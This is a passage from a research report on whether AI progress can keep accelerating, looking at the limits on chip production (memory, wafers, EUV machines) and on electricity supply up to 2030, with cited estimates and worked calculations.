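| Chip production | Years to build factories | 80% | About 100,000-fold using energy captured on Earth |

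The probabilities assume that AI does all the relevant work and that regulation or conflict does not interfere, so the overall chances are lower. The estimated room for growth in chip technology assumes a move well beyond today's type of chip.

Chip production has the highest probability because it depends least on new ideas. Doubling the number of robots and factories doubles how many more they can build, which is enough for steady growth, and any improvement in the robots makes growth accelerate. Scarce materials would slow this growth, but Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill argue that innovation has more than made up for scarcity in the past. Trammell and Korinek likewise find in their review that, across the whole economy, fully automating production would by itself greatly raise growth, while automating research alone might not.

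For chip technology, a return of about 4 would put the loop far above the threshold, yet the researchers give it only a 65% chance of sustaining acceleration, which suggests they have little trust in the estimate. They put the chance at about 90% for software, chip technology and chip production together, and about 75% without chip production. If the three loops were independent, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 97%. The researchers' figure is lower because the loops could fail for shared reasons. For example, both chip loops would be weaker if additional computing power did little to make AI better at research.

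AI will probably take over software research first, because AI companies already have the data and can test results on computers. Chip technology is likely to follow, and chip production should come last because it needs capable robots. The loop that includes chip production has the best chance of sustaining acceleration, but it would start only after years of progress in software and robotics, and it would begin with the longest delays.

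In Forethought's gradual scenario, better software and chip technology are not enough to speed up progress by themselves, and progress starts at about the pace of 2020–2024 while new factories are built. In its rapid scenario, AI software improves at least a millionfold before the gains run out, and the resulting AI finds ways to shorten the delays in making chips. This would require AI to make factories much faster to build, as well as design better chips. It would require many more robots that can build factories, so the time needed to make those robots also limits how fast chip production can grow.

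## How fast chip production can grow

The world's stock of AI computing power has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, but much of that growth came in 2023, when companies rushed to buy chips after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023 but has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. Growth may have slowed further in recent quarters, but the slowdown is not statistically significant and may only be a lull before Nvidia's next chip, Rubin, which was not yet in the company's sales for the quarter ending in July 2026.

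Growth in the stock of chips follows growth in sales with a delay. Epoch AI estimates that the stock tripled in 2025 to the equivalent of about 15 million H100s, so about 10 million were added that year. If sales grow 2.5-fold in 2026, they will add 25 million and bring the stock to 40 million, 2.7 times its level a year earlier. Another year of sales growth at that pace would bring the stock to about 100 million, and its growth would keep slowing towards 2.5-fold a year.

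These totals come from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database built from company accounts, analysts' estimates and press reports. It converts each chip into H100s based on how many 8-bit calculations the chip can perform per second, so Google's TPU v7 counts as 2.3 H100s. For most chips, the high end of the estimate is about twice the low end. The database counts chips on delivery, which can be months before a data centre switches them on, and it does not subtract retired chips.

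### More chips and faster chips

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) finds that the number of chips in the largest AI systems rose 1.6-fold a year from 2019 to 2025, and so did the performance of each chip. The two increases contributed equally to growth in computing power of about 2.6-fold a year.

The balance between making more chips and making better ones shifts a lot from year to year, because chips improve in jumps. In 2023, when the H100 was replacing the older A100, Nvidia sold fewer than twice as many AI chips as in 2022, but their total computing power was about four times as high, according to Epoch AI's quarterly figures. In the first three quarters of 2024, Nvidia sold 3.2 times as many chips as a year earlier, and their total computing power was also 3.2 times as high, so almost all of the growth came from making more chips. Google's recent growth has come from both more chips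 and better ones. Epoch AI reports that Google's shipments rose by about 65% between the second and third quarters of 2026, while the total computing power of those shipments doubled.

A faster chip can also require more factory output. Nvidia's B200 has two large dies, the pieces of silicon cut from a wafer, while the H100 has one. The B300 has 288 gigabytes of HBM, about twice as much as the H200. Some of the improvement in each chip therefore comes from using more silicon and memory.

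Buyers have also had to spend more. Epoch AI finds that a dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year since 2023. At that rate, spending has to rise by almost 70% a year for computing power to grow 2.5-fold a year.

### Packaging, memory and logic

Epoch AI estimates that the four largest AI chip designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used over 90% of packaging and HBM in 2025 but only about 12% of advanced logic wafers. It compares what their chips needed with what the factories could supply. It calculates the need by adding the chips sold to those that Nvidia and AMD were still holding or assembling, then multiplying by the contents of each chip, with an allowance for dies that fail. It assigns the result to the time when the factories did the work, which for logic wafers is two to four months before the sale.

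Epoch AI estimates the supply of wafers by dividing TSMC's revenue by the price of a wafer. In the last quarter of 2025, TSMC earned $8.0 billion from its 3-nanometre process, one of its most advanced. At about $20,000 a wafer, that is about 400,000 wafers. TSMC makes roughly 90% of such wafers, so the world total was about 445,000. TSMC does not publish its packaging capacity, so Epoch AI relies on industry analysts for that figure. Epoch AI measures memory in dollars, so a wrong guess at the price per gigabyte would change the designers' share. Such errors could move the shares by several percentage points, but could not explain the gap between a share of 90% and one of 12%.

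Packaging is the easiest of the three to expand. TSMC's CoWoS capacity has risen quickly:

| End of year | CoWoS wafers a month | Growth over the year (midpoints) |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 13,000–16,000 | |
| 2024 | 35,000–40,000 | 2.6-fold |
| 2025 | 65,000–75,000 | 1.9-fold |
| 2026 (forecast) | 90,000–110,000 | 1.4-fold |

As the new lines opened, the four designers' share of packaging fell to between 80% and 85%, according to Epoch AI's later quarterly figures.

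Memory then became the tighter limit. Sales of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) rose from about $18 billion in 2024 to $35 billion in 2025, yet its three manufacturers are almost sold out, and Epoch AI reports that the shortage should last through 2027. In *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, a March 2026 podcast interview, Dylan Patel, founder of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, traces the shortage to 2023. Memory makers were losing money that year and stopped building factories, and they started again only after prices had soared. A memory factory takes about two years to build, so he expects little new capacity before late 2027 or 2028. In the meantime, Micron has bought a Taiwanese factory that made older kinds of chips, and SK Hynix and Samsung are trying to produce more at their existing sites.

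Logic wafers were easier to get in 2024 and 2025 because AI companies could outbid makers of phones and PCs. They can't keep increasing their supply this way for long. If AI's use of advanced wafers doubled every year, it would rise from 12% of 2025 output to 96% in three years. Further growth would have to come from new factories or chips that provide more computing power per wafer.

The three-year estimate is too short in one respect, because wafer output is also growing. According to Epoch AI, the world made about 2.5 million advanced wafers in 2024 and 3.8 million in 2025. The four designers used about 11% in both years, so their use grew by roughly half rather than doubling. If output rose by 25% a year and AI's use doubled each year, AI would take about four and a half years to use all of it.

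In another respect, three years may be too long, because the 12% is a share of 3-nanometre and 5-nanometre wafers combined, and AI designers are moving to 3-nanometre wafers, which are scarcer. Patel estimates that making enough Rubin chips to draw a gigawatt of power takes about 55,000 of these wafers. The world made about 1.4 million in 2025, enough for 26 gigawatts. Patel puts the chips arriving in 2026 at 20 to 30 gigawatts. Most of them are older models, but if all were Rubin, they would use about as many 3-nanometre wafers as the world made in 2025. Apple, long the main buyer, is moving to a newer process, which frees some capacity, but AI companies will not be able to keep growing for much longer by outbidding phone makers.

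### Where the new factories will come from

Patel says a chip factory takes two to three years to build, while Amazon has built data centres in as little as eight months. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders assumed three to five years for a chip factory. On either estimate, the factories for 2027's chips must already exist or be under construction. The main difficulty is the clean room, the hall that holds the machines. Its ventilation replaces all the air every three seconds because a few specks of dust can ruin a wafer. Patel considers clean rooms the tightest limit on chip production in 2026 and 2027, since manufacturers have nowhere to put more machines even if they can buy them.

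TSMC's capital spending is expected to rise from $56–60 billion in 2026 to $80 billion in 2027 and $100 billion in 2028, according to Krish Sankar, an analyst at the bank TD Cowen quoted in Lapedus's *ASML posts results; Intel Puts High NA EUV Into Production*. That is growth of about 30% a year. Sankar says TSMC is adding 3-nanometre capacity in Taiwan and Arizona, may add some in Japan, and is converting part of an older Taiwanese factory. Wafer output will probably grow more slowly than spending because some of the money goes on more expensive machines.

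New chipmakers are unlikely to add much production this decade. Elon Musk has talked of a factory that would produce a million wafers a month, more than any existing site. Patel thinks Musk could build the clean room in a year or two but would take far longer to learn to run an advanced process, because TSMC's advantage comes from decades of accumulated knowledge. Even Intel and Samsung have struggled to match TSMC.

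### The limit set by EUV machines

Patel expects clean rooms to matter less from about 2028, when the supply of ASML's EUV machines will be the tightest limit. He estimates that a gigawatt of Rubin chips needs 55,000 3-nanometre wafers, about 6,000 5-nanometre wafers and about 170,000 wafers of DRAM, the ordinary computer memory from which manufacturers also make HBM. Each 3-nanometre wafer goes through an EUV machine about 20 times, so those wafers need about 1.1 million passes. The other wafers bring the total to about 2 million.

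A machine handles about 75 wafers an hour and runs about 90% of the time, so in a year it completes

75 × 0.9 × 8,760 hours ≈ 590,000 passes.

Two million passes therefore take about 3.4 machines working for a year, which Patel rounds to 3.5. He estimates that chipmakers already own 250 to 300 EUV machines, and that ASML makes about 70 a year, rising to 80 in 2027 and a little over 100 by 2030. There would then be about 700 machines, which at 3.5 per gigawatt could make 200 gigawatts of AI chips a year if they were used for nothing else.

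ASML has since announced faster growth. With its second-quarter results, ASML (2026) said it had capacity for about 65 standard EUV machines in 2026, planned 30% more for 2027 and was looking into another 30% for 2028. Morningstar's *ASML Earnings* calculates that this means 85 machines in 2027 and 110 in 2028. ASML would then pass 100 a year two years earlier than Patel thought possible even with very aggressive expansion. In October, ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said that planned supply for 2027 and 2028 "will not fully meet the demand" and that the company was looking for ways to make still more (Xinhua, *ASML explores capacity expansion beyond 30 pct increase for 2028*, 2026).

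This changes Patel's ceiling little, because most of the machines in use in 2030 will be ones that chipmakers already own or that ASML delivers in the next three years. Chipmakers start with 275 machines. If ASML delivers 110 a year after 2028, they would have about 755 by the end of 2030, enough for 216 gigawatts. If deliveries kept growing by 30% a year, they would have about 865, enough for 247 gigawatts. Both figures follow Patel in counting machines delivered during 2030 as if they worked all year, but ASML has to take each one apart, fly it to the customer and spend months reassembling and testing it. Leaving out the 2030 deliveries lowers the figures to about 184 and 194 gigawatts, so Patel's 200 is still a fair estimate.

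Patel's explanation for ASML's slow growth has held up less well. His first reason was that suppliers did not believe forecasts of AI demand and planned for less than their customers wanted. That was a fair description in March, but Fouquet now reports that some customers want to place orders for 2029 and even 2030. In an earnings call transcribed in *ASML Holding NV*, he expects shipments in 2026 to be more than 50% above the previous year's. Patel's second reason was that the machines are hard to make. Each needs about 18 near-perfect mirrors, mostly from the German company Zeiss, and the supply chain includes more than 10,000 companies. Patel guesses that fewer than a thousand people at Zeiss have the necessary skills, and money and confidence do not quickly produce more of them. So far, ASML has been able to plan its expansion without new clean rooms, according to Webull's *ASML Holding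 Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026). It began building a second large campus in Eindhoven in September 2026, which will probably matter more after 2028.

### What could loosen the limits

Buyers can afford to pay far more for EUV machines. The 3.5 machines needed to make a gigawatt of chips cost about $1.2 billion, while the finished data centre costs about $50 billion. If ASML doubled its prices, the data centre would cost only about 2% more. Rents also show how much buyers value computing. Patel reports that AI companies have agreed to pay up to $2.40 an hour to rent H100s, which cost about $1.40 an hour to own and run over five years. Without a shortage, the arrival of much faster chips should have pushed the rent down.

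Epoch AI cites reports that large buyers have offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix, including their EUV machines. Prepayment removes the risk that made memory makers stop building after 2023, so it could add a lot of capacity by 2029 or 2030, but it can add almost none for 2027. Patel suggests that someone could similarly offer ASML a billion dollars for the right to buy ten machines two years later, though he doubts that ASML would agree.

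Higher prices also reduce the memory that goes into other products. Patel says that the 12 gigabytes in an iPhone used to cost Apple about $50 and now cost about $150. Cheaper phones have less margin to absorb such an increase, and he projects that worldwide smartphone sales will fall from about 1.1 billion a year to 800 million in 2026 and 500 to 600 million in 2027. The AI industry gains less memory than one might expect from this decline, because the lost sales are mostly of cheap phones with little memory, and each gigabyte of HBM takes as much wafer area as three or four gigabytes of ordinary DRAM.

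AI chips would need fewer wafers if they used ordinary DRAM instead of HBM, but their processors would spend most of their time waiting for data. Memory connects to a chip along its edges, where space is limited. In the space where HBM delivers about 2.5 terabytes a second, ordinary DRAM delivers about a twentieth as much or less.

Improvements to the machines look more promising. Patel's calculation leaves out any increase in how fast EUV machines process wafers. He notes, however, that the machines are more than twice as capable as the early models and that ASML is working to double the power of their light source, from 500 to 1,000 watts. A 10% gain in speed across all machines would raise the ceiling by 10%. Memory makers also plan to stack DRAM cells vertically around the end of the decade, which would yield far more memory from each EUV pass.

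Patel thinks AI companies, if desperate enough, might also turn to factories that make older, 7-nanometre chips. These factories can work without EUV, and ASML is expanding output of the machines they use by 30% too. But each older chip does less, so a large model has to run on more of them. Data moves between chips at about a terabyte a second, compared with tens of terabytes or more within one. Useful computing would therefore grow by a smaller proportion than the number of chips.

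### What could tighten them

Export controls have so far affected who gets chips more than how many the world makes. Epoch AI estimates that Samsung shipped about 7 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to China in December 2024 alone, worth about $1.4 billion. That was almost a fifth of the world's HBM sales for the whole quarter. New American controls then closed that market and US designers took up the supply, which eased the memory shortage for American companies but worsened it for Chinese ones.

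Export controls reduce the world's usable computing power when they leave chips idle. At the end of 2025, Nvidia reportedly had about 700,000 H200 chips in stock, most likely intended for Chinese buyers once the US government approved the sales. An H200 counts as one H100, so the stock equaled about 7% of the computing power the world added that year.

Export controls could also cut production in China. China gets no EUV machines, and its factories make 7-nanometre chips with older ASML machines. ASML expects about 20% of its 2026 revenue to come from China, so a ban on selling the older machines there would affect many factories. The effect on world production would be modest in the next few years, since only about 10% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in China, including chips made there. The effect would grow towards 2030 and beyond. Patel expects China to have its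 own working EUV machines by 2030 but not to be mass-producing them yet, because ASML took five to seven years to get from working machines to mass production.

A war or a large earthquake in Taiwan would be much worse than any of these controls. TSMC makes about 90% of the world's advanced logic wafers, mostly on the island, and its factories in Arizona could replace only a small part of them.

### Growth to 2030

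Patel's ceiling is in gigawatts, but chips also do more computing per watt over time. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI tripled its power capacity in both 2024 and 2025 while its computing power grew about fourfold a year, so its computing power per watt rose by about a third a year. The table below assumes that this improvement continues and that EUV machines allow 200 gigawatts of chips in 2030. It starts from 25 gigawatts in 2026, the middle of Patel's range, and from the stock of 40 million H100s projected for the end of that year.

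| AI's share of EUV capacity in 2030 | Chips made in 2030 | Yearly growth in new computing power | Stock at the end of 2030, in H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 50 GW | 1.6-fold | 0.4 billion |
| 50% | 100 GW | 1.9-fold | 0.7 billion |
| 75% | 150 GW | 2.1-fold | 0.9 billion |
| 100% | 200 GW | 2.2-fold | 1.1 billion |
| Recent trend continues | 310 GW | 2.5-fold | 1.6 billion |

Continuing the recent trend would require about 165 gigawatts of AI chips in 2029, more than all the EUV machines delivered by the end of 2028 could support. Since phones, PCs and ordinary servers will still need advanced chips, the supply of EUV machines should begin to slow growth in 2028 or 2029, about when Patel expects.

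At the low end, AI's share of EUV machines would be slightly smaller than now, as 25 gigawatts of Rubin chips would already need almost a third of them. AI companies can outbid nearly everyone, so their share will probably rise. New computing power seems most likely to grow about twofold a year from 2026 to 2030, with a reasonable range of 1.6-fold to 2.2-fold. The range could be too low if EUV machines become much faster, and too high if the memory shortage lasts beyond 2027 or something stops production in Taiwan. A single company could grow faster than this by taking a larger share of the world's chips, which is one reason the growth of the largest training runs need not slow as much as the total. In a report commissioned by Google DeepMind, Epoch AI judged that the obstacles to those runs growing on trend until 2030 could probably be overcome.

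The evidence partly supports Allyn-Feuer and Sanders. They were right that more money cannot quickly produce many more factories. The number of EUV machines is on course to grow about 20% a year, far short of the 85% growth in wafer output that their highest estimate of need would require. But their low estimate of the chips needed to do a tenth of the world's work is 2 billion H100s, and the stock would pass that level between 2031 and 2034 if growth continued at the same rates after 2030. Chip production rules out transformative AI by 2043 only if each digital worker needs a great deal of computation.

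The surge that GATE's default settings produce in 2027 is not possible, because investors cannot get a memory factory finished a year early, however high an adjustment cost they pay. GATE's treatment of investment is more realistic for the end of the decade, since ASML, TSMC and the memory makers are all expanding in response to the money being offered.

Faster hardware research, as in Davidson and colleagues' model, would offset part of the shortage. In the table, better efficiency alone triples the computing power of each gigawatt of chips between 2026 and 2030. If AI helped engineers double the yearly improvement in efficiency from a third to two thirds, growth in the 50% case would rise from 1.9-fold to 2.4-fold a year without more EUV machines.

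This range implies that the stock of computing power will grow between 10-fold and 28-fold from the end of 2026 to the end of 2030. For Jones and Tonetti, even the larger increase would raise output by only about 3% unless it lets AI take over work that people do now.

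## Whether electricity is a limit or a cost

Some analysts expect electricity to run short before AI chips do. *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes electricity as the tightest constraint on American computing capacity. Such a claim can mean that the world produces too little electricity, that electricity costs too much, or that data centres cannot connect to it soon enough. Neither the amount nor the price looks likely to hold AI back much before 2030. Connection delays are a more serious problem, though analysts disagree about how easily companies can get round them.

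### How much electricity AI uses

Power capacity, measured in gigawatts (GW), is the maximum rate at which a site can draw electricity. Energy, measured in terawatt-hours (TWh), is the amount of electricity the site uses over a period. A year has 8,760 hours, so a site that draws 1 GW all year uses 8.76 TWh.

According to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, AI data centres had about 30 GW of capacity at the end of 2025, roughly the peak demand of New York State. The processors use about 40% of this, and much of the rest goes to cooling.

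Data centres of every kind, including those that do no AI work, used 485 TWh of electricity in 2025 and will use 950 TWh in 2030, according to *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* by the International Energy Agency (IEA). The IEA's annual outlook of November 2026 puts the 2030 figure at about 1,000 TWh, as Kitson (2026) reports in *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*.

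Data centres' electricity use would rise by 515 TWh over five years, or about 100 TWh a year. World electricity use is growing by about 1,100 TWh a year and should reach 33,600 TWh in 2030, according to Down To Earth's *Global electricity demand set to surge through 2030*. Data centres would take less than a tenth of that growth and use about 3% of the 2030 total. The IEA's *Electricity demand is set to grow strongly through 2030* forecasts that solar power alone will add more than 600 TWh a year, so one year's growth in solar output would cover five years' growth in data centre demand. AI will not run into a worldwide electricity shortage in the next few years, though an economy made many times larger by automated industry would need far more energy.

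The increase is harder to absorb in the United States. American data centres used 183 TWh in 2024, about 4% of the electricity the country generated, according to Knowledge Problem's *Booming AI Demand Collides With the Grid*. American AI data centres could need 100 GW by 2030 if recent growth continues, according to Epoch AI's guide *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026). All of American industry used an average of 120 GW in 2025. The IEA expects far less growth. Its *The Age of Electricity has arrived, underpinned by strong demand growth* forecasts that total US electricity use will rise by close to 2% a year, which would add about 52 GW of average demand over five years for all purposes, including cars and heating.

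### What electricity adds to the cost of computing

Suppose a campus with one gigawatt of capacity costs $41 billion, somewhat less than Patel's figure of $50 billion. At full load it uses about 8.8 TWh a year, which at $70 per megawatt-hour costs $0.61 billion. IT equipment makes up two thirds of the construction cost and lasts perhaps five years, while the buildings, cooling and power equipment last perhaps 20. Before interest, the yearly cost in billions of dollars is

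27.3 ÷ 5 + 13.7 ÷ 20 + 0.61 = 5.47 + 0.68 + 0.61 = 6.76.

Electricity is 9% of the cost of compute, so doubling its price would raise that cost by about 9%. Electricity would have to rise to about $840 per megawatt-hour, twelve times the assumed price, to double the cost of compute.

The share depends on the assumptions:

| Change to the example | Electricity's share of yearly cost |
|---|---|
| None | 9% |
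| Investors require a return of 10% a year | 7% |
| The campus draws 70% of its capacity on average | 7% |
| IT equipment costs half as much, or lasts ten years | 15% |
| Electricity costs $140 per megawatt-hour | 17% |
| IT equipment costs half as much and electricity costs $140 | 26% |

Interest lowers electricity's share of the cost because most of the money is spent on the campus before it opens. Cheaper chips raise the share, and chips would be cheaper if the current shortage ended. Even in the last row, electricity is only about a quarter of the cost.

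Delay costs a data-centre owner much more than expensive electricity does. A finished campus that stands idle for a month loses about $510 million in depreciation, about ten times the $51 million that doubling the price of electricity would add to its monthly costs. Energy Innovation's *Dodging the Firm Fixation for Data Centers and the Grid* notes that data-centre owners are willing to pay more for power than the average customer because their other capital costs are so high. CSIS therefore judges potential sites by "speed-to-power", meaning how soon the chips there can get electricity.

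Other customers can't absorb a price rise so easily. In the first quarter of 2026, wholesale electricity prices in the mid-Atlantic and Midwestern states were 76% higher than a year earlier. Ostrovsky cites an independent market monitor's finding that data centres caused up to a quarter of the increase. Some observers instead blame the regional grid operator's flawed demand forecasts, and note that prices rose much less in Texas, which also has many new data centres. From 2020 to 2025, states with the most data centres often had smaller price rises than the country as a whole, because a grid that sells more electricity can spread its fixed costs over more units. Higher prices could still hold AI back indirectly if voters whose bills rise persuade governments to block new sites.

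### Why connection takes so long

A grid must be able to meet demand in its busiest hours, so a large new customer may have to wait more than five years to connect while new lines, transformers or power stations are built. More than 2,500 GW of projects are waiting for a connection worldwide, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030*. That figure includes power plants and storage as well as large customers such as data centres, so it does not measure unmet demand.

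The equipment is scarce too. Orders for gas turbines rose by 70% in 2025. The IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) lists turbines, transformers, grid connections and new transmission lines as bottlenecks, alongside memory and advanced packaging. AI companies have outbid phone makers for chips, but paying more does not get a transmission line built quickly, because the line may need permission from many landowners and local governments.

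Local opposition adds to the wait. The IEA reports that communities are increasingly resisting data centres over prices and pollution. According to an analysis that Ostrovsky cites, nitrogen dioxide levels rose sharply near a Memphis data centre after Elon Musk's company xAI installed gas turbines there. Some places have declared moratoria on new data centres, and lawsuits are challenging these as unconstitutional, according to a headline in the newsletter Faster, Please!

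Announced capacity is therefore a poor guide to how much will open. OpenAI's Stargate project should exceed 9 GW by 2029, but in April 2026 it had 0.3 GW running, according to Epoch AI. Part of the gap is ordinary construction time, since work was under way at six more American sites. The IEA counts 93 large AI sites with a projected capacity of about 50 GW (Morales 2026, *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*).

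The IEA estimates that about 20% of planned data-centre capacity is at risk by 2030, according to Arab News' *Energy will decide the outcome of the global AI race*. As long as computing power doubles every year, losing a fifth of it delays growth by about four months. The larger worry is that developers will scale back their plans as they learn how long they must wait for electricity.

### Ways around the queue

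Ho, Edelman and colleagues argue in *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?* (Epoch AI, December 2025) that power is less of a bottleneck than most people think. They reason that energy costs little compared with chips, so companies that can afford the hardware can also afford to pay extra to get power sooner. Companies could burn gas on site, build solar farms with batteries, or use less power when the grid is busiest.

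On-site gas power has already worked at moderate scale. Ostrovsky reports that xAI used gas turbines to get a 140-megawatt data centre running in 122 days. Large turbines have a backlog of several years, but MishTalk's *AI Data Centers Build Their Own Power Plants* reported that smaller turbines, engines and fuel cells were still available, and that companies were combining many of them to match the output of a full-sized power station. Meta plans to run a campus in Ohio without a grid connection.

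A data centre without a grid connection needs spare generators for breakdowns and sudden changes in demand. The IEA calculates that developers must install 30% to 70% more generating capacity than the data centre uses. The extra capacity is expensive, but even if it tripled the price of electricity in the example above, compute would cost only 18% more. Supply is the bigger difficulty. By early 2026, developers had begun clearing land or building at only about a fifth of the planned American on-site gas projects. The IEA expects such plants to power 15 to 27 GW of data centres by 2030, between a seventh and a quarter of the 100 GW that Ostrovsky thinks American AI could need.

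Solar power can grow quickly where it is profitable. According to Works in Progress, the highest solar output on the main Texas grid rose from 4 GW in December 2020 to 29.8 GW in September 2025, or about 50% a year. Solar panels there average perhaps a quarter of their peak output, so the added panels supply about as much energy as six one-gigawatt data centres use running day and night. Those data centres would still need another source after dark, because today's batteries usually run down within a few hours. The growth of solar also lowered the value of midday power in Texas from 93% to 39% of the value of power in the most expensive hour. Data centres that did more of their work at midday would get cheaper electricity, but they would leave expensive chips idle at other times.

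The most promising option may be to use the existing grid better. Ostrovsky cites an estimate that American grids could have 76 GW of spare capacity if data centres cut their yearly energy use by 0.25%, with the cuts made at times of peak demand. For a site that runs constantly, 0.25% is about 22 hours a year without power, or 44 hours at half power. The campus in the example would lose computing worth about $17 million a year, far less than the cost of a single idle month. The IEA estimates that flexible connection rules and better use of existing lines could allow up to 1,600 GW of the projects now in queues to connect.

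But the 76 GW is a national total, and much of it may not be where companies want to build. A new site also needs a physical connection and transformers, even if its operator promises to switch it off for a day a year. Operators dislike interrupting training runs, and grid companies are cautious because the power an AI data centre draws can swing by more than half its capacity within a second. On-site batteries help with both problems, and data centres worldwide could have 20 to 25 GW of them by 2030. Ostrovsky acknowledges that data centres would already be cutting their use at peak times if it were easy.

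Supplying 10 GW to a single site would be harder still. Training the largest models could take that much power by 2030, and the biggest American power station has a capacity of about 7 GW. Companies could instead divide the work between sites. Epoch AI has outlined a 10 GW training run spread over a dozen data centres thousands of kilometres apart, though it expects developers to build sites of several gigawatts first.

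### Whether chips or power will run short first

Forecasts of chip production imply more AI chips than data centres could run on the electricity the IEA expects them to use. If AI gets only a quarter of the world's EUV capacity in 2030, chipmakers will still produce about 180 GW of AI chips from 2026 to 2030. The IEA's forecast increase in electricity use, 515 TWh, equals an average of 59 GW. If new sites draw 70% of their capacity on average, that increase would support about 84 GW of new capacity over the five years. Another 30 GW of chips could replace all the older ones in existing AI data centres, which would leave more than 60 GW of chips without a data centre to run in.

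The IEA's forecast would also mean much less computing power than the forecasts based on chip production. According to the figures behind the chip forecast, a gigawatt of chips made in 2026 provides about as much computing power as a million H100s, and that amount rises by about a third with each later year's chips. If 17 GW were added each year, the world would have the equivalent of about 180 million H100s at the end of 2030, or 250 million if owners also replaced all their older chips. The lowest forecast based on chip production is 400 million. Between the end of 2026 and the end of 2030, the stock would grow fourfold to sixfold instead of at least tenfold.

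Some evidence supports the lower figure. Total electricity use by data centres grew by 17% in 2025, in line with the IEA's projection. Use by AI-focused data centres grew by 50% in the year that the stock of AI computing power tripled. More efficient chips explain part of that difference. The rest could come from chips that were not yet switched on or not fully used, or from different definitions of an AI data centre.

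Spending by technology companies suggests that the IEA's forecast is too cautious. The largest companies invested more than $400 billion in 2025 and expected to invest about $700 billion in 2026. The 2026 sum would pay for 17 one-gigawatt campuses at $41 billion each, which matches the yearly pace implied by the forecast. Some of the money goes on other things, but smaller companies and governments also build data centres. The forecast therefore implies that AI investment will grow little after 2026. Yet the capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI.

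The IEA sees more room for growth after 2030, once investment has eased some shortages. Before then, companies will probably connect more chips than the IEA expects, but not all that factories could supply. Computing power in 2030 is therefore more likely to be near the bottom of the range set by chip production (around 400 million H100s) than in the middle.

A fixed limit on the gigawatts connected each year would slow growth more than a longer wait at each site. If every site waits an extra year but the industry connects as many gigawatts a year as it otherwise would, computing power arrives a year late and then grows at its usual pace. Under a fixed limit, the gap between the chips available and the chips running keeps widening. Shortages of turbine factories, electricians or grid planners could each create such a limit, but all three can expand within a few years.

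### The United States and China

China has much more electricity to spare. It generated 10,161 TWh in 2024, compared with 4,393 TWh in the United States, and added around 540 GW of capacity in 2025, according to the newsletter China AI Dispatch. Tech Trenches' *China Built the Grid Under the AI War* reports that 315 GW of the new capacity was solar and 119 GW was wind. If solar panels average 15% of their peak output and wind turbines 25%, they would supply an average of about 77 GW, more than twice the capacity of all the world's AI data centres at the end of 2025.

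China also has more spare generating capacity than the United States. A grid's reserve margin is its generating capacity beyond peak demand, as a percentage of that peak. China's is 80–100%, while American regional grids have about 15%, according to *AI experts return from China stunned* (Roytburg, 2025). A Chinese data centre can therefore often use power stations that already exist. In the United States, the power plants waiting to connect to the grid have nearly twice the capacity of all those operating at the end of 2024, according to The Daily Star.

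Sources disagree about whether industrial electricity is cheaper in China than in America. The Daily Star cites Bank of America analysts who put the Chinese price 30% below the American one, while Tech Trenches puts it slightly above. The difference hardly matters for AI, since a 30% discount would lower the cost of compute in the example by less than 3%.

Spare capacity helps China more than cheap power does, because Chinese chips do less work per watt than Nvidia's. If the hardware cost the same, a chip that used three times as much electricity for the same work would make that work only 18% more expensive. But it would also need three times the power capacity, which is far easier to find in China. Abundant electricity has not made up for China's shortage of good chips. China has received only a small share of the world's AI chips, and it has been slower than the United States to build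 data centres and bring computing power online, according to Bernstein research analysts cited by The Daily Star. The United States has the chips, and it has a better chance of fixing its power shortage soon, because a gas plant or a battery is much easier to build than an advanced chip factory.

### Electricity in formal models

GATE's only limit on energy is the distant heat limit. Two newer studies from energy and climate economics model AI's energy use more directly.

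Kim, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Efficiency vs Demand in AI Electricity*, add AI computing to the Global Change Analysis Model (GCAM), which calculates how energy supply, demand and emissions develop together. In their version,

electricity use = operations performed × electricity per operation.

In the main case, demand for AI computing, measured in operations, rises by 2.5% when income rises by 1%, and falls by 0.7% when the price of computing rises by 1%. If chips never become more efficient, American AI uses about 420 TWh in 2030 and 830 TWh in 2050, or around 10% of the country's electricity.

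Kim and colleagues then vary the assumptions. If efficiency doubles every 2.34 years until 2035, electricity use falls to levels they consider implausibly low. It falls less if efficiency improves more slowly, by roughly 180% per decade. Changing the response to price alters electricity use by no more than 5%, while raising the response to income from 2.5% to 3.5% increases it by about 150% by mid-century. They conclude that electricity prices would do little to restrain AI, and that the outcome depends mainly on how fast demand grows and how long efficiency keeps improving.

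The conclusion about efficiency is sensible, but the model's AI industry is much smaller than the real one. In the main case, electricity use doubles between 2030 and 2050 with no change in efficiency, so computing grows by only 3.5% a year, whereas worldwide it has recently grown 3.3-fold a year. The model's figures for 2030 imply about 2 × 10^28 operations that year, a twenty-fifth of what the world's chips could already perform in a year by January 2026. Its electricity use is plausible only because it assumes that each operation takes about 80 times as much energy as on an H100.

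Fast efficiency gains reduce electricity use in the model because demand for computing grows too slowly to offset them. A doubling of efficiency every 2.34 years is an improvement of 34% a year, and Epoch AI finds that the leading AI chips have improved even faster, by 40% a year. But recent figures also show computing growing 3.3-fold a year. Dividing that by the 1.4-fold efficiency gain, as the same equation does, gives growth in power use of about 2.4-fold a year.

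The weak effect of price has a similar cause. With these elasticities, a change of only 5% in demand implies a change of about 10% in the price of computing. The price of AI computing has fallen by far more than that since 2023, so the real response to price could be much larger. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they leave out local grid constraints. Economic growth is also an assumption in GCAM, so their model cannot show a power shortage slowing the economy.

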